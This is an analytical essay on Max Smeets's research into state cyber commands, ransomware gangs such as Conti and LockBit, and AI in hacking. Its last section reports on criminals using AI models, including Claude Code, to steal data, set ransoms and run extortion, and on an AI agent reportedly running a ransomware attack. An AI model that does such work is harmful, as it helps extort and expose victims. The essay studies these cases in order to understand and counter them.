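Some cyber commands are not allowed to operate in peacetime, or need a parliamentary mandate first, as in Germany and the Netherlands. They are not even allowed to spy. Their hackers therefore spend years rehearsing, while private companies and intelligence agencies can offer them real work. If war comes, these commands have to attempt the hardest kind of operation with people who may never have done one.

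When Smeets judges a cyber force from outside, he therefore looks first at its legal mandate. He also looks at the size of its cyber range and for close ties to intelligence services, which operate every day. He says many European ranges cost a few million, which buys a very limited imitation of a real network, and he puts the US Army's investment at a billion. *The Opportunities and Challenges of Military Cyber Exercises*, an essay he wrote with Brita Achberger, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the expected cost of the US Department of Defense's planned global training environment at roughly $1 billion. If that is the same project, he was comparing a plan for a worldwide system with single national ranges, though the gap would still be huge even after a large correction.

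He gives little weight to headcounts, since many people in Germany's large cyber command do IT work. He also discounts published rankings of cyber power and states' performance in international exercises.

He has studied one of those exercises, Locked Shields, which NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn runs every year. National "blue" teams defend simulated systems against a "red" team, and judges combine automated and manual scores, according to the wiki entry *Locked Shields*. The entry also lists Smeets's longer case study, a 2022 paper for the CyCon conference. In their essay, Smeets and Achberger see two main benefits. Organisers can record and analyse the teams' moves, and a country can demonstrate skills that it can't display in a military parade.

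Smeets and Achberger mainly question how realistic Locked Shields is. The exercise lasts a few days, while a real attacker may wait months between getting in and doing anything. Officials who see only a short burst of destructive attacks may also miss the long, quiet campaigns that Smeets had described with Harknett. Early versions gave teams extra points for helping each other, but the organisers struggled to measure cooperation or reconcile it with a competition. Smeets and Achberger work from the exercise's format, rules and participation figures, and offer no data on whether participants get better at their jobs. Locked Shields is mainly about defence, so a high score would be weak evidence that a country can attack.

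### The Dutch command and the British force

Smeets contrasts the Dutch Defence Cyber Command with the UK's National Cyber Force. The Netherlands has a well-respected intelligence service, but its cyber command had never deployed independently when Smeets gave the interview. Pijpers, writing from inside the Dutch armed forces, thinks Smeets has identified a real weakness. He says that without a legal framework for acting outside armed conflict, the command can't exercise properly or challenge its people, and so can't keep them. *Offensive Cyber Operations and Combat Effectiveness After Ukraine* (Soesanto and Gajos, 2025) quotes a similar complaint from the command's leader in 2019, that lawyers were blocking the experts' imagination and creativity.

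Britain set up its cyber force in 2020 as a partnership between the Ministry of Defence and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Smeets likes the design because it can give staff a daily mission, which keeps up their skills and gives them a reason to stay.

The comparison favours Britain on organisation, but its force's results remain largely unknown. Soesanto and Gajos write that the force has never conducted an offensive operation in peacetime. That is a bold claim about a secretive organisation, and the British operations they cite, against the Islamic State, took place by 2017, before the force existed. In *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects*, a book the force itself paid for, MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) report an almost complete lack of primary evidence on the force's operations.

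The Dutch position may also be changing. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the Netherlands has moved beyond wartime-only operations, but so far only to intelligence sharing and coordination.

### Why allies rarely share

Smeets (2022) argued in the journal *Security Studies* that states have little incentive to share exploits and tools with governments that can't build their own, even though code is easy to copy. Selling a fighter jet to an ally doesn't make the seller's own jets worse, but if an ally exposes a shared exploit, the supplier loses the use of it too. Economists call goods like exploits rivalrous because one person's use leaves less for others.

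Investigators may also blame the supplier for something its ally did, although a state might sometimes welcome the confusion. States have better incentives to share espionage tools, according to The National Interest's *Why NATO Countries Don’t Share Cyber Weapons*, because spies are less likely to expose the code and the supplier may get some of the intelligence.

Teaching an ally to find flaws on its own doesn't use up the teacher's exploits, so Smeets expects states to share training and facilities more readily than the exploits themselves, at least with close allies. In 2016, for example, the French company Thales built the Dutch command's cyber range.

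NATO's answer is what it calls "sovereign cyber effects". A member offers to achieve a result, such as disabling an enemy's server, without telling the others how, and keeps command of the operation. At least nine members had signed up by 2022. The arrangement protects members' secrets, but a lawyer at US Army Cyber Command expected it to make coordination difficult because the NATO commander isn't in charge of the operation. The arrangement also doesn't add to what a member can do by itself.

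Sepich thinks Smeets underrates the scope for sharing exploits. Allies could pool exploits for software that only their adversaries use. Russia, acting alone, took a similar approach when it launched NotPetya through an accounting program popular in Ukraine. Sharing only such exploits would remove the danger of someone turning one against its supplier, but the first ally to use an exploit could still make it useless to the rest.

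### What outsiders can see

Nakayama (2023), reviewing the book for *International Affairs*, wanted a more detailed comparison of how states organise their forces and more on the sociology of cyber operations. The lack of detailed comparison is a serious gap in a book about organisation. PETIO is a good list of what a force needs, but without close comparisons it is hard to tell whether the Dutch command's main problem is its mandate, its budget or its separation from the intelligence service. Smeets's ranking of the elements also rests more on practitioners' experience than on a test.

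Another weakness of the count of seven states is that several European states could have carried out operations without appearing on Smeets's list. Smeets himself provides the best evidence for this. He considers reports by private security companies the most useful guide to what a state can do, but Western companies mostly see their clients' networks, while Western governments mostly hack targets elsewhere. A company may also keep quiet about an operation by a friendly government, particularly if that government is a client. Kaspersky, a Russian company, used to publish good research on Western hackers, but Smeets says such reports have become rare over the past decade.

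Smeets has never held a security clearance and acknowledges that this limits what he can know. After his talks, former officials sometimes tell him he would see that his conclusions are wrong if he knew what they had planned, and he has no way to check. But people with access also disagree. Ash Carter, the US defence secretary during Glowing Symphony, thought the military's cyber options against the Islamic State were limited and often ineffective, while some generals thought they worked very well.

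Secrecy hides operations that states chose not to carry out, as well as those that succeeded. After Stuxnet, the United States prepared a plan, Nitro Zeus, to damage critical infrastructure across Iran if nuclear talks failed. It never used the plan, so outsiders cannot tell how well it would have worked. The count of seven is therefore a minimum. The organisational argument is more reliable, because anyone can check whether the law lets a command operate in peacetime.

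### Ukraine's volunteers

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is the largest test so far of what experienced hackers can do in a war. Russia carried out at least one well-timed strike, disabling 30,000 satellite modems on the day of the invasion, but other operations failed, including an attempt on the power grid. Smeets attributes these failures to problems that arise at every stage of an operation, for Russia as for anyone else. He warns against concluding that NATO's forces are better, since the Russians have combat experience and some NATO units have never carried out a cyber effect operation.

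Other evidence mostly supports Smeets. Kerttunen, in *Military Cyber Capabilities in War and Society*, finds that attackers in the war have tried many methods without significant military benefit, and that few countries can support combat with deployable cyber forces. Ukraine's government recorded 997 critical and high-severity incidents in 2022, 367 in 2023 and 48 in the first half of 2024. At an annual rate, that is a fall of about 90% from 2022, rather than the 95% that Soesanto and Gajos get by comparing half a year with a full one. Total incidents, however, rose by 60% between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024, probably because Russia turned to a broader search for battlefield intelligence. Smeets also thinks that Ukraine and the big technology companies now disclose less than they did at the start of the war, which may explain some of the apparent calm.

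Ukraine's own attacks are harder to reconcile with *No Shortcuts*. According to Soesanto and Gajos, Ukraine didn't spend time setting up a cyber command or a legal department for one. It worked with volunteers abroad and hackers at home, and treated almost any Russian organisation online as a target, including banks, pharmacies and theatres. They conclude that quantity beats quality in a long war, because defenders improve and important targets get harder to break into.

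Most of this is low-grade disruption, like the smashed car window, so it doesn't refute Smeets's claim that precise operations are hard. But a country at war may not need much precision. If constant disruption is worth having, a government could skip much of PETIO and still hurt its enemy. However, some of the most impressive results, such as the destruction of a Russian drone supplier's data in July 2025, are the hackers' own claims. Outsiders also don't know whether Ukraine's armed forces and intelligence services have their own hacking units, which might be doing the difficult work. And a European government that attacked pharmacies would probably break the law of armed conflict as Europeans understand it.

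### How many commands operate now

Huskaj (2025), in *A Global Policy Perspective on Offensive Cyberspace Operations*, disagrees with Smeets more directly. He writes that at least 40 states could mount cyberattacks by 2019, four times as many as in 2011, and that low barriers to entry have in effect levelled the playing field. He doesn't break down what those states could do, an omission Smeets had criticized in such estimates years earlier. His examples also give his argument little support. WannaCry was indiscriminate and made North Korea very little money, and the SolarWinds intrusion, which he attributes to a small group within Russian intelligence, was espionage. The examples do show that a poor or small actor can cause serious trouble, but Smeets's classification already includes a category for North Korea.

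More recent sources don't give a new total. Germany's military hackers are known to have broken into an Afghan telecoms company in 2015 to track a hostage negotiator's phone. Soesanto and Gajos count this as an offensive operation, but by Smeets's definition it was espionage, so it doesn't add Germany to his list. CEPA sums up NATO as "many defend, but few fight". European interest in offensive cyber operations has nevertheless grown enough that EU Cyber Direct's *The risk of making offensive cyber the new shiny silver bullet* cautions against expecting too much of them.

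The United States is far more active than other states. Its Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025 and expected to exceed that in 2026, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). The command defends networks as well as attacking them, so only some of those missions will have been cyber effect operations. But even the defensive missions give its people regular work against real opponents, which a command allowed to operate only in wartime can't offer.

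## Ransom War and his views on AI in hacking

After *No Shortcuts*, Smeets considered writing another book about states, perhaps on NATO or on why governments set up cyber commands. But he kept seeing reports of ransomware, malicious software that criminals use to lock a victim's data until somebody pays. He told Hear This Idea that he couldn't find a book or article on it by a political scientist. He thought criminologists hadn't dealt with it properly, and the other studies he found were very technical.

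*Ransom War: How Cyber Crime Became a Threat to National Security* came out in 2025, and its subtitle states its main claim. After arguing in *No Shortcuts* that people overrate cyber commands, Smeets argued here that they underrate criminals. He said that in one recent year, most meetings of COBRA, the British government's emergency committee, were about ransomware. He also pointed to the harm to individuals, including breast cancer patients whose photographs criminals published after a hospital chain refused to pay.

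The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, complicates the argument of his first book. The criminals got into the billing system but did not reach the operational technology that runs the pipeline. The company shut the pipeline down itself, partly because it couldn't bill customers and partly to stop the malware from spreading. Smeets may be right that sabotaging a chosen physical system is hard, but that difficulty offers less protection if worried owners will shut the system down themselves.

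### Conti's payroll

The book's main case is Conti, which Kirkus Reviews describes as the world's largest ransomware group for several years. Smeets compares such groups to startups. Some groups rent out their software and brand to outside hackers, known as affiliates, which lets them grow quickly but gives them less control. Conti kept more of its people on a payroll and had a human resources department, which discussed whether staff could work from home.

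*Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of the ransomware group Conti's finances and staffing, traced over $80 million in likely ransom payments to Conti and its predecessor. The true total is probably higher, since researchers can only count the payments they find. Smeets says groups like Conti have money and people that many state hackers lack. These groups also get constant practice on real victims, which he thinks many European cyber commands need and can't get.

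Outsiders know all this because Conti's support for Russia prompted a leak. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Conti's leaders announced their "full support" for Russia. They softened the statement within hours, but an insider soon began publishing the group's internal chats, more than 60,000 messages in all, according to The Cipher Brief's *Fighting Back Against the Ransomware Gangs*. Both *Ransom War* and *Money Over Morals* draw on these messages, which are unusually good evidence about a criminal group because the staff were writing to each other and not to victims or journalists.

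Conti kept operating after the leak. That April it attacked Costa Rica's government, disrupting tax collection and customs for weeks, and the country's new president declared a national emergency. Smeets calls this the only hacking campaign that has ever led a state to do so. But by May, Conti had abandoned its name. Victims had stopped paying because they feared breaking sanctions on Russia, according to The Cipher Brief. The war had also divided Conti's members by nationality, and the leak had destroyed trust within the group.

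Farwell (2026), reviewing *Ransom War* for the US Army War College Press, found it well written, with relevant examples and concrete arguments. My main reservation is that Conti may not be typical of ransomware groups.

Smeets notes that other gangs rely on affiliates, and a later leak from one of them, Black Basta, shows a much less orderly group. One of its hackers attacked a large American hospital chain, felt guilty, and had to push the group into banning hospital targets.

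### Why victims pay thieves

Unlike most hackers, who want to go unnoticed, ransomware gangs need publicity because their next victims have to believe that paying will work. In *The Ransomware Trust Paradox*, a 2024 conference talk, Smeets describes how gangs try to convince victims that they will unlock files and delete stolen data. They need to be known as criminals who keep their word, and they depend on journalists and security companies to spread that reputation.

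Victims can check a gang's promise to unlock their files more easily than its promise to delete their data. Affiliates of LockBit, another large gang, typically offer to unlock two files for free to prove they have a working key, but they can't prove that they have deleted every copy of the stolen data. In February 2024, an international police operation that included Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) seized LockBit's servers, and it emerged that the gang had often kept the data of victims who paid. LockBit also didn't ban the affiliate who attacked a children's hospital in Toronto, although it had said it would.

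The NCA gave Smeets supervised access to the seized data. He found that LockBit had 194 affiliates at its height, according to WeLiveSecurity. Of these, 110 negotiated with a victim and 80 collected a ransom. Almost 60% collected no ransom, even though LockBit supplied the software and the brand. Some may never have tried, but the figures fit his older argument that tools are not enough without capable people.

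Many victims negotiated badly. Some told the criminals straight away that they had no backups, and others sent copies of their insurance documents, which showed how much they could pay. Smeets also compared press coverage of 100 companies that paid with coverage of 100 that refused. He told Computer Weekly that the companies that paid were more likely to have a story written about them, which he described as a Streisand effect. He concludes that fear of bad publicity is a poor reason to pay. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't show that paying causes publicity, because companies are more likely to pay after severe attacks, which are also more newsworthy. Smeets calls the analysis initial and hopes to test it further.

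### Attacking the brand

If gangs depend on victims' trust, governments can undermine it. Smeets wants policies that do this, and a code of ethics for journalists and security companies so that their reports don't advertise the gangs. LockBit is his best example, because the police exposed its lies as well as seizing its servers. When the gang tried to relaunch, it received only eight ransom payments between December 2024 and April 2025.

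Computer Weekly compares that figure with the 80 affiliates who collected ransoms before the takedown, but the two numbers measure different things over different periods. Eighty successful affiliates mean at least 80 payments in about 21 months, or nearly four a month, compared with fewer than two a month after the relaunch. The real fall was probably much larger, since affiliates could collect more than once. It is harder to tell how much of the fall came from damage to LockBit's reputation and how much from the loss of its servers and affiliates.

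Destroying a brand also doesn't remove the people behind it. Some of Conti's members moved to Black Basta, which reportedly took more than $100 million in its first year and a half. In *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, Smeets, Herczeg and colleagues address this by separating effects on one gang from effects on the whole criminal ecosystem. They grade each intervention on its severity, its scope, how long its effects last, whether gangs can reverse them, and the signal it sends. By that standard, the end of Conti badly damaged one gang but did much less damage to ransomware as a whole.

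In *The Ransomware Playbook and How to Disrupt It* (2025), Smeets divides a ransomware gang's work into 11 stages and examines what governments have done to disrupt each. He calls for stronger national strategies and more international work. The report draws on a tracker of government actions, including arrests, sanctions and the recovery of ransom payments. Cybil Portal (*Ransomware Countermeasures Tracker*, 2025) describes the tracker as a baseline for later studies of effectiveness, so it isn't yet evidence that these actions work.

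International work against ransomware is difficult partly because some states benefit from it, a subject Smeets discussed in Lawfare's *‘Ransom War’ with Max Smeets* (2025). A state can disguise a destructive attack as ransomware. Russia's NotPetya looked like ransomware but gave victims no way to recover their files, so its purpose was destruction. A state can also tolerate criminals who attack its rivals. The Cipher Brief describes an implicit bargain in which Russian gangs can operate as long as they don't harm domestic interests, and the person who leaked Black Basta's chats accused the gang of hacking Russian banks. The German think tank SWP (2025) sees signs that the divide between state and non-state hackers is collapsing. However, a state that tolerates a gang doesn't necessarily direct it, and Conti's declaration of support for Russia doesn't show that it took orders from the government.

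### Making sense of stolen files

Smeets's fullest remarks on AI come from the Hear This Idea interview, which probably took place in January 2025. At the time, he was judging entries to *Binding Hook*'s AI essay prize, which had just closed, and *Ransom War* wasn't out yet. His remarks predate Claude Mythos, Anthropic's April 2026 model, by more than a year.

Smeets called himself "ambivalent" about where AI would lead and said this might partly reflect the limits of his knowledge. He expected attackers and defenders to use it at every stage of an operation. Some of the essay writers thought AI was already transforming the discovery of software flaws. Others thought it would mostly find the easier ones, and that the most interesting exploits would still require the best people to work for a long time.

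Smeets worried most that criminals would use AI to summarise stolen files. They might take gigabytes of data from a company in Latin America without being able to read the language or tell which documents were damaging. With AI summaries, they would know what they had and could press the victim harder. Smeets conceded that "hard evidence is not there yet". He thought the size of ransoms would be a poor indicator because it depends on many other things, and suggested watching whether criminals became more explicit in negotiations about what they had taken.

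His own LockBit research gave the worry little support. He found that the affiliates had so many victims that they preferred to move on to the next one rather than spend time searching stolen data for compromising material. But they made that choice when searching took a lot of human time, which AI reduces.

Supporting evidence began to appear later in 2025. Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The model also analysed victims' financial data to set the ransoms, according to the account reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant* (2025). SentinelLABS's *LLMs & Ransomware* found that language models were speeding up the sorting of stolen data and the negotiations, but were not producing fundamentally new tactics.

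The closest match to Smeets's prediction is FulcrumSec, an extortion group that breaks in by simple methods and uses AI afterwards. Uren (2026) describes in *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* how the group tells victims what it has taken and why that justifies the price. After stealing data from the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, the group said a team of AI agents had analysed the company's private models, and it demanded $25 million. In another case, it claimed to have paid for the analysis with an OpenAI key stolen from the victim.

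This is the explicit bargaining that Smeets suggested watching for. Much of the detail comes from the criminals, who have a reason to make the stolen data sound valuable, and it is unclear whether the method brings in more money. RUSI's *Beyond the Hype*, by Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl, nevertheless largely agrees with Smeets that AI may matter most in exploiting data after the theft. It also warns about the resale of old stolen data, for which criminals launched a marketplace called Leak Bazaar in March 2026. MacColl has worked with Smeets on ransomware, so their views are not entirely independent.

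### Mythos and the barriers to hacking

Mythos is most relevant to exploits, the element of PETIO that Smeets ranks last. Kemba Walden, a former acting US national cyber director, warned that it can hack nearly anything (Walden (2026), in *Former national cyber director*). Thorsten Holz, a researcher quoted in Max Planck Society's *Claude Mythos, ChatGPT-5.5 and cybersecurity*, says the new feature is autonomy. An attack rarely works the first time, and these models can test it, work out what went wrong and try again. This supports the essay writers who expected AI to transform how flaws are discovered.

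Lyne and MacColl doubt that this will change ransomware much, because gangs already have more potential victims than they can handle. When the group Cl0p used one flaw to take data relating to over a thousand victims, it seems to have struggled to manage them all. This supports Smeets's low ranking of exploits, at least for criminals who don't mind whom they attack. A cyber command that needs to get into a particular network has more to gain from a new exploit.

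AI may also shorten how long exploits stay useful, which was the subject of Smeets's early work on cyberweapons. Microsoft fixed 570 flaws in its July 2026 monthly update, up from about 200 in June, and some of them may have been in somebody's stockpile. But attackers can also use AI to study a patch and build an exploit for anyone who hasn't installed it, and Uren expects many organisations never will. Old flaws could therefore remain useful against unpatched targets even as zero-days become harder to keep.

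The autonomy that Holz describes matters more for people, the element that Smeets ranks first, because much of skilled hackers' work is trial and error. According to Uren, one hacker used several language models to breach nine Mexican government agencies within weeks. That would be an impressive result for a small team. But the hacker struggled to make money from the access, as did another person who broke into at least 14 companies.

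Running the rest of the operation is still a problem for AI. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig described JADEPUFFER as ransomware that an AI agent ran from start to finish, and Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, reported it as the first such attack. Lyne and MacColl dispute this, saying that a human chose the targets, built the infrastructure and oversaw the attack. The software also didn't keep the keys needed to unlock victims' files, and its ransom note gave a payment address copied from Bitcoin's documentation. A gang that operated like this would soon lose the reputation it relies on. Splitting the work between a human operator and an AI agent, as Baciu described in *3AM Hits European Schools* in November 2026, may be more practical.

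None of these cases involved destroying a chosen physical system at a chosen time, which Smeets considers the hardest kind of operation. AI could help with the code and perhaps with understanding the target. It might also make practice on a cyber range more useful, but it can't give a cyber command legal permission to operate in peacetime.

Asked what would change his mind about AI, Smeets mentioned Mark Zuckerberg's prediction that it would do the work of a mid-level engineer. He reasoned that a model able to write code for a software company could also write malware for an intelligence service. He thought hacking would become "qualitatively different" once cyber commands used such AI frequently, with the right data and infrastructure for testing. Models can now do much of that engineering work, but it is hard to know how often cyber commands use them. Criminals' use of AI becomes known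 because victims and security companies investigate it, but cyber commands have good reason to keep their own use secret. They could therefore be using AI in the way Smeets described for some time before outsiders found out.
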